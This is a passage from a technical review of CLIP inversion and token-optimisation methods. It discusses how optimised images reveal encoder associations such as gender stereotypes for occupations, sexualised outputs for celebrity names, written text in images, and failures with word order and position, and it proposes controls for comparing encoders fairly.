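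Implicit Inversion uses no pretrained generator. It represents the picture as a small neural network that computes the colour at each pair of coordinates, and optimises the network's weights while CLIP stays frozen. The full version starts from a blurred picture whose caption resembles the prompt. It adjusts coarse features before fine ones and adds a loss that keeps the image's embedding close to those of retrieved photographs. On 10,000 COCO captions, the results were as follows, with CLIP similarity given as the cosine times 100.

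| Method | FID | CLIP similarity | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Inversion, full version | 72.5 | 38.6 | 9.5 |
| Implicit Inversion, plain version | 92.7 | 46.9 | 9.5 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 22.7 | 5.7 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 36.9 | 8.4 |
| CLIP-Inv, which optimises pixels | 140.1 | 61.4 | 4.8 |

CLIP-Inv had by far the highest similarity and the lowest Inception Score, which D'Orazio and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the target embedding. In their own method, too, the more realistic pictures had lower similarity scores. The plain version of that method starts from random weights and has neither the rotation nor the loss based on retrieved photographs. Adding these components improved FID from 92.7 to 72.5 but lowered CLIP similarity from 46.9 to 38.6.

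This comparison does not show that the rotation helped, because the full version adds three components at once. The team tested components separately on 1,000 captions, but the table of results has no version that removes only the rotation. Without the coarse-to-fine schedule, FID was 185.1. Without both the schedule and the rotation, it was 111.3, so also removing the rotation improved the result. The text discusses this last version as if it lacked only the rotation. If the text is right and the table's label is wrong, the rotation improved FID only slightly, from 111.3 to 107.1. Either way, the evidence for the rotation is weak, and most of the improvement may come from the retrieved photographs.

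The plain version is more useful for studying associations because it shows what CLIP scores highly without adding a layout or photographs from another collection. However, its images look less like photographs.

### Dimensions that carry little meaning

Ordinary images seem to leave some of the space in an embedding unused. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) measured how much the embeddings of about a million images and a million texts vary in each direction. They sorted the directions by variance and found that it dropped sharply near the end of the list. In CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used version, 164 of the 768 dimensions lay beyond this drop.

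Removing these dimensions barely affected how well CLIP classified ImageNet photographs. The right category was among its first five guesses in 91.1 per cent of cases, compared with 91.2 per cent before. Removing the same number of dimensions at random lowered the figure to 89.3 per cent.

| Encoder | Noise dimensions | Accuracy, all dimensions | Accuracy, noise removed | Accuracy, random dimensions removed |
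|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14 of 512 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 118 of 768 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

The images with the strongest values in CLIP's noise dimensions were mostly placeholders that websites show when a picture is unavailable. These dimensions seem to account for little of the modality gap, because removing them raised the average cosine similarity of matching image-caption pairs by only about 0.001 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.016 in SigLIP.

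They may still be a weak point in token optimisation. The cosine counts every dimension, so an optimiser can raise it by matching the phrase's embedding in directions that photographs hardly use. Grzywaczewski and colleagues examined photographs and captions, not optimised images, but their method suggests a way to check. Let $Q$ be the projection onto the noise dimensions. For embeddings of length 1, the score splits into two parts:

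$$v\cdot t=(v-Qv)\cdot(t-Qt)+Qv\cdot Qt$$

If the second part is much larger for an optimised image than for photographs of the same subject, some of that image's high score comes from dimensions that contribute almost nothing to recognising ordinary pictures.

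## What the images show besides the thing named

Even an image that passes every check on its score contains details the phrase does not mention. Premise 3 is that the model associates such a detail with the phrase, and that the detail is not an accident of one run. Repeated runs can rule out accidents, since a detail that appears in 98 of 100 images is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a detail can appear every time for reasons other than the model's association with the phrase, so "association" needs a more exact definition.

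### Defining association

Take a phrase $p$ and an attribute $a$ that the phrase does not state, such as "a lawn mower" and grass. Collect images that show the subject equally well, some with the attribute ($X_a$) and some without it ($X_{\neg a}$), and otherwise alike. The strength of the association is the difference between their average scores:

$$A(a,p)=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X_a}\cos\big(V(x),T(p)\big)-\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X_{\neg a}}\cos\big(V(x),T(p)\big)$$

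The encoder associates grass with lawn mowers if $A$ is positive. The mower itself doesn't count as an association, because the phrase "a lawn mower" names it. An image of a mower generated from that phrase is a depiction, which shows only that the encoder connects the words with the object.

Co-occurrence is a property of the training data, here how often grass appears in pictures whose captions mention lawn mowers. It is a likely cause of an association in the model, but training could strengthen, weaken or lose the connection.

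Some details appear because the image has to show something. A person in a picture has some apparent sex, age and skin colour, even if nothing in the phrase favours any of them. To check whether such a detail is only a default, one can subtract the same difference computed for a neutral phrase $p_0$, such as "a person". The table shows this with invented scores.

| Phrase | Images of women | Images of men | $A$ for women | After subtracting "a person" |
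|---|---|---|---|---|
| a person | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0 |
| a person with a high-paying job | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0 |
| a nurse | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

An optimiser would tend to draw men for the first two phrases, but not because the job is high-paying. Only the nurse's sex depends on the occupation.

Optimisation also exaggerates small differences. In the simple model used earlier for grass and garages, the odds of one image over another grow exponentially with the difference in score. If the unsteered generator draws men and women equally often and $\beta$ is 390, a score lead of 0.01 for men gives odds of $e^{3.9}\approx49$, so 98 per cent of the images show men. A lead of 0.02 gives more than 99.9 per cent. The share of images therefore shows which attribute scores higher but is a poor measure of the gap.

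### Mechanics and nurses

*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of this kind. They optimised pixels directly against OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, so the people in the images could not have come from a generator trained on photographs. Each run started from random noise and took 3,400 steps, with the resolution rising from 64 to 128 and then 224 pixels a side. The program averaged the score over randomly shifted, recoloured and noisy copies of the image, and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

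They made 100 images for each phrase and had another OpenAI model, CLIP ViT-B/32, classify each as showing a man or a woman.

| Phrase, slightly shortened | Classed as men | Classed as women |
|---|---|---|
| A successful student in university | 98 | 2 |
| A person with a high-paying job | 96 | 4 |
| A person with a low-paying job | 97 | 3 |
| A thief, dangerous person, criminal | 96 | 4 |
| A firefighter at a blazing fire | 99 | 1 |
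| A construction worker at a construction site | 99 | 1 |
| A mechanic in an auto repair shop | 97 | 3 |
| A nurse in the pediatric ward | 0 | 100 |
| A kindergarten teacher in a classroom | 0 | 100 |
| A midwife in the delivery room | 0 | 100 |

With 100 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of men in the student images is about 93 to 99 per cent, so chance does not explain the result. But high-paying jobs, low-paying jobs and crime all gave nearly the same result, so the student images are weak evidence that CLIP associates success with men. Men may be its default for a person. Kazemi and colleagues do not report a run with "a person", which would settle this. The contrast between nurses and mechanics is much better evidence of an association, because a single default cannot explain both.

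When the phrase specified the sex, as in "a male nurse", at least 98 of the 100 images showed that sex, so the method could produce images of either sex in these roles. Scoring the images of female mechanics against the phrase without "female" would have provided an estimate of $A$, but the paper does not include this comparison.

The classifier is a weaker part of the design. It had to choose between "man" and "woman" even when the figure was ambiguous, and it came from the same developer as the guiding encoder. It might class a vague figure in a repair shop as a man because of the setting. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of error in its own classifier, which sometimes inferred a person's sex from clothing when most of the person was hidden. Human raters with an "unclear" option would have been a better check.

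Other uses of CLIP guidance have shown similar associations. *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) found that adapting a face generator towards "doctor" produced mostly men and adapting it towards "nurse" produced mostly women, although its method changes the generator's weights. The *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes a run of VQGAN and CLIP that started from a photograph of a person who identifies as Black and used the phrase "an American person". The person's skin became lighter as the run went on.

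In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured such changes systematically with three frozen text-to-image generators. They searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor from the phrase "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised the noise to raise the score for that phrase. With CLIP as the scorer, 36.2 per cent of the images that initially showed non-White people ended up classed as White, and more than 26 per cent of those showing women ended up classed as men. Most images of White people were still classed as White.

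These generators also receive the phrase, so their own defaults may cause part of the change. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), two commercial image generators drew people classed as white more than 96 per cent of the time from neutral prompts. However, images of non-white people kept their classification more often when Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the score instead of raising it, and a change caused by the generator alone should not depend on whether the score is raised or lowered.

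The same team found larger shifts with two scorers trained on human preferences. With one, 76.1 per cent of non-White images became White, and with the other, 89.2 per cent did. These figures are weak evidence about CLIP itself, because preference training can change how a scorer treats faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that preference-trained scorers favour attractive faces and that plain CLIP shows a different pattern, even though many of those scorers started out as CLIP models.

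### Sexual images from harmless phrases

Kazemi and colleagues also obtained sexual images without asking for them. They generated 100 images for each of nine celebrities' names and ran them through the safety checker of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The checker flagged 9 to 94 images per name for the five women, with an average of 66, and 7 to 22 for the four men, with an average of 14. These counts changed considerably with the encoder's training data.

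Some of the images for "a successful female student in university" showed bras or partial nudity, although Kazemi and colleagues did not count them. The clothing is more informative than the sex of the student in the neutral images, because a default way of drawing students would not explain why adding "female" changes the clothes.

The checker flagged the images from three runs with the phrase "A beautiful landscape", each started from different noise. Kazemi and colleagues then compared the embeddings of the phrase and the optimised image with those of 11,913 words, which included lists of obscenities and body parts. The 20 words closest to the phrase were harmless, such as "scenic" and "peaceful", but the 20 closest to the image were mostly obscene insults, and none had anything to do with landscapes.

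An image that truly matched the phrase would probably be close to "scenic" as well. The landscape image may therefore be partly adversarial, and the obscene words may be closest only because the image lies outside the region of ordinary photographs. The safety checker's result is not independent evidence, because the checker also relies on a CLIP encoder. Establishing an association would require having people look at the pictures, or scoring sexual photographs against "a beautiful landscape".

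The evidence is stronger for the name with 94 flagged images. Many of the words closest to the name's text embedding were sexual, and this comparison uses no images. The 200 words closest to an ordinary internet photograph of the same person also included several sexual ones. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that CLIP's undisclosed training data probably contains a considerable amount of sexual material. They also caution that biases found by generating images may not appear when CLIP is used in other ways.

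### When the picture spells the phrase

Optimised images often contain the phrase in writing. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2022) optimised coloured curves instead of pixels or tokens, and its drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" had letters resembling "Yeti" in a corner. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) showed that VQGAN can write text too. In its VQGAN images, words such as "peas" and "police" appeared beside or instead of the things they name. Frans, Soros and Witkowski believed that a generator like VQGAN could not write text because it was trained on natural images.

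This is partly because CLIP's image network responds similarly to a written word and to the thing it names. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines individual neurons in a CLIP model. According to OpenAI's announcement of the results, one neuron responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and writing such strings over a photograph of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. In an example described by The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

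Materzyńska and colleagues measured this connection using the image network alone. They used it to embed photographs and pictures of printed category names, then matched each photograph to the closest name. The match was correct for 15.6 per cent of photographs from 365 kinds of places and 10.6 per cent of photographs from the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Chance would give less than 0.3 per cent in both cases.

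CLIP can also match spellings that have no meaning. Given a picture of a printed string, it found the same string among 20,000 candidates 76 per cent of the time for real English words and 62 per cent for random letters. An image that spells "lawn mower" can therefore score well just because it contains the right letters, without revealing anything about what the encoder associates with mowers.

Some lettering in the images may still reflect an association with the phrase. Peas often come in packets with "peas" printed on them, and Materzyńska and colleagues suspect that labels and signs led CLIP to confuse objects with their names. A packet with a brand name on it would be better evidence of an association than the bare word. Meaningless strings are a useful comparison because they aren't printed on products. The prompt was more likely to appear as text in images made with VQGAN and CLIP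 when it was a meaningless string than when it was a real word, perhaps because a meaningless string gave the models nothing else to draw.

To separate the two kinds of content, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix $W$ that keeps only part of each embedding. The program then maximises

$$\cos\big(W\,V(G(z)),\;W\,T(p)\big)$$

One version was trained to ignore writing. It learned to give a photograph similar embeddings with and without a word pasted on it, and to stop matching printed words to their text. A second version was trained to do the opposite. A penalty kept the rows of $W$ close to perpendicular and of length 1, so that the matrix selected directions in the embedding without stretching them. Without this penalty, the version that ignores writing produced the same red pattern for every phrase.

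One study generated 1,000 images from real words and 1,000 from meaningless strings, then ran text-recognition software on them. A word counted as detected if it covered more than a tenth of the image and shared at least two letters with the phrase. The reported differences imply a detection rate of about 30 per cent for ordinary CLIP, 55 per cent for the version trained to spell, and close to zero for the version trained to ignore writing. Some images made with the version trained to ignore writing still had a texture that resembled Asian scripts.

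Using the matrix to ignore writing also raised CLIP's accuracy on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, from 49.4 to 77.2 per cent. However, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7 to 50.4 per cent. The matrix therefore removes some other visual information too, so an association that disappears when the matrix is applied may have depended on more than the lettering.

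Newer text-to-image models also write phrases into their images. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) describes a GPT image model that drew a toaster labelled "Toaster for Elderly".

### Abstract nouns and double meanings

An abstract noun gives the model no object to depict, so everything in the picture is either an association or filler. The CLIPDraw picture for "Happiness" has smiling faces and fireworks, "Enlightenment" has a monk-like figure, and "Self" has a body with several heads. CLIPDraw makes its pictures from curves, so their content cannot come from a generator trained on photographs. Frans and colleagues warn that such symbols reflect CLIP's training data and not necessarily human culture.

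They suggest that the several heads evoke the idea of a self with more than one outward personality. A more mundane explanation is that the program averages the score over eight randomly cropped copies of the drawing, so if a face raises the score for "self", drawing several heads puts a face in more of the crops. Crowson and colleagues also had trouble with unwanted duplicates in VQGAN-CLIP. Their interpretation would be more convincing if the extra heads remained when the program scored only the whole picture, or if photographs of several faces scored higher for "self" than photographs of one.

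Frans and colleagues chose nearly all their published drawings to illustrate particular behaviours, so the drawings don't show how often those behaviours occur. Kazemi and colleagues' picture for "an interested person" has enlarged ears, which suggests that optimisation may turn an association between interest and listening into a caricature, but a single example can't show how often this happens either.

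Ambiguous words can produce scenes that few photographs would show. For "Fast Food", CLIPDraw drew hamburgers, a McDonald's logo and two people running a race. To see why, suppose the first coordinate of an embedding measures hamburgers and the second measures running, and the phrase's embedding is $(0.9,\ 0.44)$. A picture with only hamburgers, $(1,\ 0)$, has a cosine of 0.9 with the phrase. A picture that mixes the two in the phrase's proportions has a cosine of 1, so the optimiser adds some runners.

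The runners are evidence that the phrase's embedding still contains the other sense of "fast". They do not show that the encoder associates hamburgers with running. To test that, one would score pictures of runners against "a hamburger", which doesn't contain the ambiguous word.

### Negation, number and who does what

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, a recent study of how CLIP-style encoders handle the position of objects, begins from the observation that they often behave as if a phrase were a bag of words. In this study, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain that the encoders struggle to connect attributes with the right objects. A rough model of such an encoder is

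$$T(p)=\sum_i w_i+\varepsilon(p)$$

where $w_i$ is the contribution of word $i$ and $\varepsilon(p)$ is a small part that depends on word order. "A big dog chasing a small kitten" and "a big kitten chasing a small dog" have the same sum and differ only in $\varepsilon$. The optimiser will include a dog, a kitten, something big and something small, because each raises the score. But if the right arrangement scores only 0.002 higher than the wrong one and $\beta$ is 100, the odds in its favour are $e^{0.2}\approx1.2$, and 45 per cent of the images will be wrong.

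When Kazemi and colleagues tried the first of these phrases, they got a big kitten chasing a small dog. One picture is weak evidence, since an encoder that ignored word order completely would still get about half of such pictures right. They cite stronger, direct evidence from earlier experiments by other researchers, in which shuffling the words of a sentence hardly changed its CLIP score. For a picture of a yellow lemon and a purple eggplant, CLIP also gave the lemon's colour as purple, apparently because the word "purple" accounted for the eggplant.

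Associations can also affect who does what in an image. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports that a text-to-image model given the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting" showed her listening to a meeting instead. When "blonde" replaced "disabled", the model showed the woman leading. The two prompts have the same grammar, so word order cannot be the whole problem. The paper used a trained text-to-image model rather than token optimisation, but the same comparison would work for both.

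The encoder is likely to represent negation poorly for the same reason it represents word order poorly. If "without" contributes little to the embedding, then "a garden without a lawn mower" has nearly the same embedding as "a garden with a lawn mower", and the optimised image will probably contain a mower. This would not show that the encoder associates mower-free gardens with mowers.

Like Fort and Whitaker, Frans and colleagues exclude things by subtracting 0.3 times the score for a second phrase. For "Hashtag", subtracting the score for "Words and text" reduced the amount of writing in the drawing. In many other cases, subtracting a second score had no noticeable effect.

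The same method also controlled the number of objects. The drawing for "a realistic painting of a sailboat" had many boats, and subtracting the score for "many sailboats" left only one. CLIP must therefore respond somewhat differently to one boat and many, and OpenAI's researchers found neurons that appear to count. The extra boats may again come from the crops, since a crop without a boat scores poorly. One should run the phrase again without cropping before attributing the extra boats to the encoder.

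Phrases also give poor control over position. Frans and colleagues found it hard to make the program move a sailboat to the other side of the picture. Chew and colleagues have since shown that the encoders often completely miss objects away from the centre. They used photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture, and had each encoder choose among four descriptions, such as "a pot", "a chair" and "a pot and a chair". Objects on the furniture are usually near the centre of the picture. All 17 encoders did worse when the object was under or beside the furniture.

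| Encoder | Correct, object near the centre | Correct, object off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| SigLIP | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| NegCLIP | 50.4% | 22.6% |

NegCLIP's developers trained it with deliberately difficult wrong captions to make it more discriminating, but it still does no better than guessing on off-centre objects. The gap also remained in artificial images where the object's size was fixed and only its position changed. In the models that Chew and colleagues examined more closely, the image network contained information about off-centre objects but lost it when combining everything into one embedding.

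In token optimisation, the encoder has less influence on the edges of the picture, at least when the program scores the picture as a whole. A fence at the edge is therefore more likely than one in the middle to come from the generator. Random crops should reduce this difference by moving different parts of the picture to the centre.

Chew and colleagues did not test word order, negation or counting. The work they cite on bags of words mostly dates from 2023 and 2024, so it is unclear how far these failures persist in the newest encoders. It is sensible to score correct and rearranged versions of a complicated phrase against a few real photographs before interpreting a picture made from it.

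### Scoring real photographs instead

Associations can also be measured without generating images. In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) ranked the 108,501 face photographs in FairFace, which were chosen for demographic balance, by their similarity to phrases such as "Photo of a dentist". They did this for 33 healthcare roles with four CLIP models, including the ViT-B/16 that Kazemi and colleagues had studied, and recorded who appeared in the top 100.

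Depending on the model, men made up 1 to 10 per cent of the top faces for "nurse" and 88 to 95 per cent for "ambulance driver". The average for "midwife" was 5.75 per cent. The results for nurses and midwives agree with those from the optimised images, which is good evidence that at least these associations don't come from the optimisation.

For other roles, the results differed between models. Men made up 78 per cent of the top faces for "dermatologist" with CLIP ViT-B/16 but 24 per cent with ViT-B/32, although OpenAI trained both. An optimised image of a male dermatologist would therefore be weak evidence about CLIP models in general.

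Looking only at the top 100 also exaggerates differences, though less than optimisation, which looks for a single image with an even more extreme score. Suppose the scores for photographs of men and women each follow a normal distribution, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A random photograph from the higher-scoring group scores higher than one from the other group 64 per cent of the time. But if the groups are the same size, the higher-scoring group makes up about 85 per cent of the top 100 out of 108,501.

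Girrbach and colleagues used a measure that avoids this problem. For a word $c$, they took the difference $A$ between the average scores of images showing women and images showing men, and divided it by the standard deviation $s(c)$ of all the scores:

$$d(c)=\frac{A(\text{woman},\,c)}{s(c)}$$

This measure uses all the images, not just the highest-scoring ones. But the images may not match in other respects, so clothing or background may account for some of the difference.

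They then compared associations with co-occurrence in the training data. They used CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, because OpenAI has not released its own data. They used automatic classifiers to label about 200 million people in the collection by apparent sex. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "client", they took the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

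Girrbach and colleagues fitted a straight line to these shares, and it predicted 57 to 71 per cent of the variation in $d(c)$, depending on which photographs they used to measure it. Direct co-occurrence is therefore a good but incomplete predictor of what these encoders associate with a word. They suggest that some of the remaining variation comes from indirect connections, where a word often appears alongside another that is linked to men or women. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with images of non-White people.

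LAION-400M also suggests how much optimisation can exaggerate an imbalance in the training data. About 42 per cent of the people in it appear to be men and 35 per cent women, with the rest unclear or mixed, so men make up about 55 per cent of those with a clear label. If OpenAI's data had a similar balance, that modest majority could be enough to make men the default in nearly all optimised images. One can't infer the composition of the data from the images.

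Testing a model directly on real photographs can measure how often it ranks a man's photograph above a woman's for "nurse" in a particular collection. Synthesis cannot provide such a rate over real inputs. Knowing that 94 of 100 optimised images were sexual is not enough to work out how often the encoder would confuse an ordinary portrait with a sexual image.

But someone has to choose what to measure. FairFace has labels for sex, race and age, so Siddiqui and colleagues could find differences in those but not in clothing or background. Few people would think to check whether a model associates "a successful female student in university" with underwear, or "fast food" with runners. OpenAI likewise expects many of CLIP's biases to be hard to anticipate. Optimised images can suggest details to look for, and matched photographs with and without a detail can then show whether the association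 exists and how strong it is.

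## Comparing what different encoders produce

Two of OpenAI's CLIP models rank very different faces highest for "dermatologist", so even encoders from the same developer can have different associations. Premise 4 fails when a detail appears whichever encoder guides the search, because the detail may then come from the procedure. One can test this premise by generating images for the same phrase with several encoders and comparing the results.

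### What a fair comparison keeps constant

Only the encoder should change between runs. The generator, phrases, starting tokens, random crops and number of iterations should stay the same. The starting tokens should also be random, because a seed photograph selected by CLIP for every run would influence the images made with the other encoders too.

Identical settings can still favour one encoder. Lao Beyer and colleagues chose their settings with CLIP as the guide, and a learning rate that suits CLIP may be too high or too low for SigLIP. An experimenter can tune the settings separately for each encoder on phrases not used in the comparison, or check that the results hold at several settings.

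The comparison also needs many runs per encoder, because two runs with the same encoder can differ. Suppose grass appears in 80 of 100 runs with one encoder and 60 of 100 with another. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12. With only ten runs each, the margin would be about 39 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

Some differences between encoders can't be removed, most obviously input resolution. TiTok's images are 256 pixels wide, and the program has to shrink or enlarge them to fit the encoder. An encoder with 16-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel input into 196 patches and a 512-pixel input into 1,024, so the 512-pixel version can respond to finer detail. One way to estimate this effect is to compare the 224-pixel and 336-pixel versions of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that exchanging the text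 networks of these two models hardly affects how well they classify images, which suggests that their embedding spaces are very similar. If their optimised images differ, resolution is a likely reason.

Encoders also have their own text tokenizers, which split a phrase into the pieces that the text network processes. "Lawn mower" might be two pieces for one encoder and four for another. Each encoder was trained with its tokenizer, so replacing the tokenizer would break the encoder. Trying several wordings of each phrase at least shows whether a result depends on a particular wording.

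Encoders also differ in the size of their gradients. Adam cancels this difference when the loss consists only of the encoder's score, but not when the loss also contains a penalty on large tokens. If the program maximises SigLIP's logit $\tau\cos+b$ instead of the cosine, the gradient of the score is $\tau$ times larger. With $\tau=100$, the penalty's influence relative to the score would fall to a hundredth of what it was. Using cosines for every encoder reduces the problem, and leaving out the penalty avoids it.

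### Putting the scores on a common scale

Raw scores from different encoders are not comparable. A CLIP cosine cannot exceed 1, but a SigLIP logit can. Converting the logit back into a cosine would not help much, because the typical cosine of a good match also depends on the encoder's modality gap and training loss.

What can be compared is how an image scores relative to real images. Let $s_E(x)$ be the score that encoder $E$ gives image $x$ for the phrase, $s_E^{0}$ its average score for unrelated photographs, and $s_E^{1}$ its average for photographs that fit the phrase well. The rescaled score is

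$$h_E(x)=\frac{s_E(x)-s_E^{0}}{s_E^{1}-s_E^{0}}$$

The value of $h_E$ is 0 for a typical unrelated photograph and 1 for a typical good match. Multiplying all of an encoder's scores by $\tau$ and adding $b$ leaves $h_E$ unchanged, so it can be computed from either SigLIP's cosines or its logits.

Lao Beyer and colleagues' average CLIP scores were 0.12 for random photographs, 0.31 for the best-matching ones and 0.40 for the images optimised from those, so the optimised images have a rescaled score of $0.28/0.19\approx1.5$. The average SigLIP scores were −16.2, −1.3 and 3.5, which gives $19.7/14.9\approx1.3$. Both encoders score the optimised images higher than the best-matching photographs, by a broadly similar margin. The adversarial images from pixel optimisation have rescaled scores of 2.5 for CLIP and 0.1 for SigLIP. CLIP selected the best-matching photographs in this example, which probably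 makes them a stricter standard for CLIP than for SigLIP. A proper comparison should use photographs chosen by people or selected using existing labels.

A simpler method is to rank the optimised image for the phrase by counting, for each encoder, how many of the same set of real photographs score lower. The rank stays the same under any conversion that preserves the order of the scores. However, optimised images often outscore every photograph, and the rank then doesn't show by how much. This happens mainly when an encoder scores images that it guided, so ranks work better when it scores images made with a different encoder.

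### Cross-scoring

In cross-scoring, each encoder scores the images made with every other encoder. The following example, with invented numbers, uses three encoders, A, B and C, the phrase "a lawn mower", and a reference set of 1,000 photographs, half of which show lawn mowers. Each result is the percentage of reference photographs that the encoder scores lower than the optimised image.

| Image, and the encoder that guided it | Scored by A | Scored by B | Scored by C |
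|---|---|---|---|
| Mower on grass (A) | 99 | 93 | 95 |
| Mower on grass with a dog (B) | 62 | 99 | 58 |
| Coloured texture, no visible object (C) | 24 | 21 | 100 |

All three encoders rank the mower on grass above more than 90 per cent of the photographs, although only A was used to make it. They may therefore share an association between mowers and grass. A and C rank the image with the dog only slightly above the photographs without mowers, so the dog may be an association specific to B. Only C ranks the texture highly, and people see no mower in it, so it is an adversarial image.

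The scores alone would not always distinguish a peculiar association from an adversarial image, since both score highest with the encoder that guided them, so someone also has to look at the images. The scores also apply to whole images, so B might rank the image of the mower on grass highly because the mower is unusually clear, even if the grass makes no difference. To settle this, one can use all three encoders to score matched photographs of mowers with and without grass, and do the same for the dog.

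The method in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) could also help here. It hides random combinations of image patches and words, records how the similarity changes, and estimates a contribution for each patch, each word and each pair of them. For the image made with A, this would show whether B's score depends on the patches with grass or only on those with the mower. The paper proposes the method partly for comparing models such as CLIP and SigLIP 2.

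An association that all three encoders seem to share may still come from the generator, since they all used the same one. Scoring the matched photographs would rule this out.

### Changing the training data

No published study seems to use token optimisation to compare CLIP, OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 under the same settings. OpenCLIP is an open-source project that trains CLIP models on public data, and MetaCLIP is Meta's version of CLIP. The closest comparison is by Kazemi and colleagues, who optimised pixels without a generator. They repeated their count of sexual images for nine celebrities' names with three encoders that share the ViT-B/16 architecture. One was OpenAI's, and the other two were OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, a similar collection of about 2 billion captioned images. The table gives the number of images per 100 that the safety checker flagged.

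| Name | OpenAI's data | LAION-2B | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 9 | 6 | 50 |
| Woman 2 | 94 | 43 | 53 |
| Woman 3 | 80 | 11 | 29 |
| Woman 4 | 60 | 7 | 20 |
| Woman 5 | 88 | 19 | 32 |
| Average, women | 66 | 17 | 37 |
| Man 1 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Man 2 | 22 | 1 | 4 |
| Man 3 | 9 | 25 | 19 |
| Man 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Average, men | 14 | 11 | 11 |

For the women, the average falls from 66 with OpenAI's model to 17 with the LAION-2B model. The procedure was the same, so it can't explain this difference by itself. The women's average is higher than the men's with all three encoders, which suggests a shared association, but its strength depends heavily on the encoder. Results for individual names vary more. Woman 1 has few flagged images with OpenAI's model and 50 with the LAION-400M model, while Man 3 has the most with the LAION-2B model.

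Kazemi and colleagues see the results as a reason to curate training data more carefully, and point to earlier reports of explicit images in LAION-400M. Their data support a difference between the two LAION models, since LAION-400M gave the higher count for eight of the nine names. The comparison with OpenAI's model is less secure because the safety checker uses one of OpenAI's CLIP models and may respond more readily to images made with a related encoder. Kazemi and colleagues report no count for a neutral phrase such as "a woman", so it is unclear how much of the difference depends on the names.

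They also tested the effect of training data by comparing images from three CLIP models that all use a ResNet-50 image network. One was trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs, one on 15 million pairs from a collection called YFCC15M, and one on 12 million from CC12M. The models trained on less data gave poorer images, and the team suggests that successful inversion depends closely on the scale of the data. The evidence is a set of example pictures, though, and the three collections differ in their sources as well as their size. Whatever the cause, if a detail is missing from the images of a model trained on less data, the model may lack the association, or its images may be too poor to show it.

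### Separating the data from the loss

OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP have different training data, losses, architectures and tokenizers, so comparing the images steered by each would not show why the images differ. Isolating one cause requires two encoders that differ in little else.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, trained an encoder that can be used to compare training losses with the architecture and data held fixed. They trained OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 architecture, including its text network and tokenizer, on LAION-400M with SigLIP's sigmoid loss. OpenCLIP models with the same architecture and data but the softmax loss already existed.

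Schaffer and colleagues used the encoder to study individual image patches, not to make images. For each patch, they computed the cosine between the patch's vector and the embedding of a phrase naming the object in the photograph. The object's patches scored higher on average than the background in only 22.5 per cent of photographs with the sigmoid loss and 5.7 to 9.4 per cent with the softmax loss, depending on the length of training. Across all nine softmax models with this architecture, trained on 80 million to 2 billion images, the figure was between 3.4 and 11.3 per cent. By this measure, changing the loss had a larger effect than changing the amount of data, although the background scored higher in most photographs with either loss.

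The researchers attribute any difference between the encoders to the loss, but the loss may not be the only cause. They also took some optimiser settings from SigLIP's recipe, and they trained only one such encoder. In their experiments with small artificial datasets, changing only the random seed sometimes reversed the results.

The team has released the sigmoid encoder's weights, so anyone can use it to guide a generator. Several other useful pairs are also available.

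| Difference to test | Pair of encoders | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and the sigmoid version, both trained on LAION-400M | Some optimiser settings |
| Training data | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B | How often training repeats each image |
| Input resolution | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 and 336 pixels | Some extra training at 336 pixels |
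| Training tasks | SigLIP and SigLIP 2 | Languages in the data, tokenizer |

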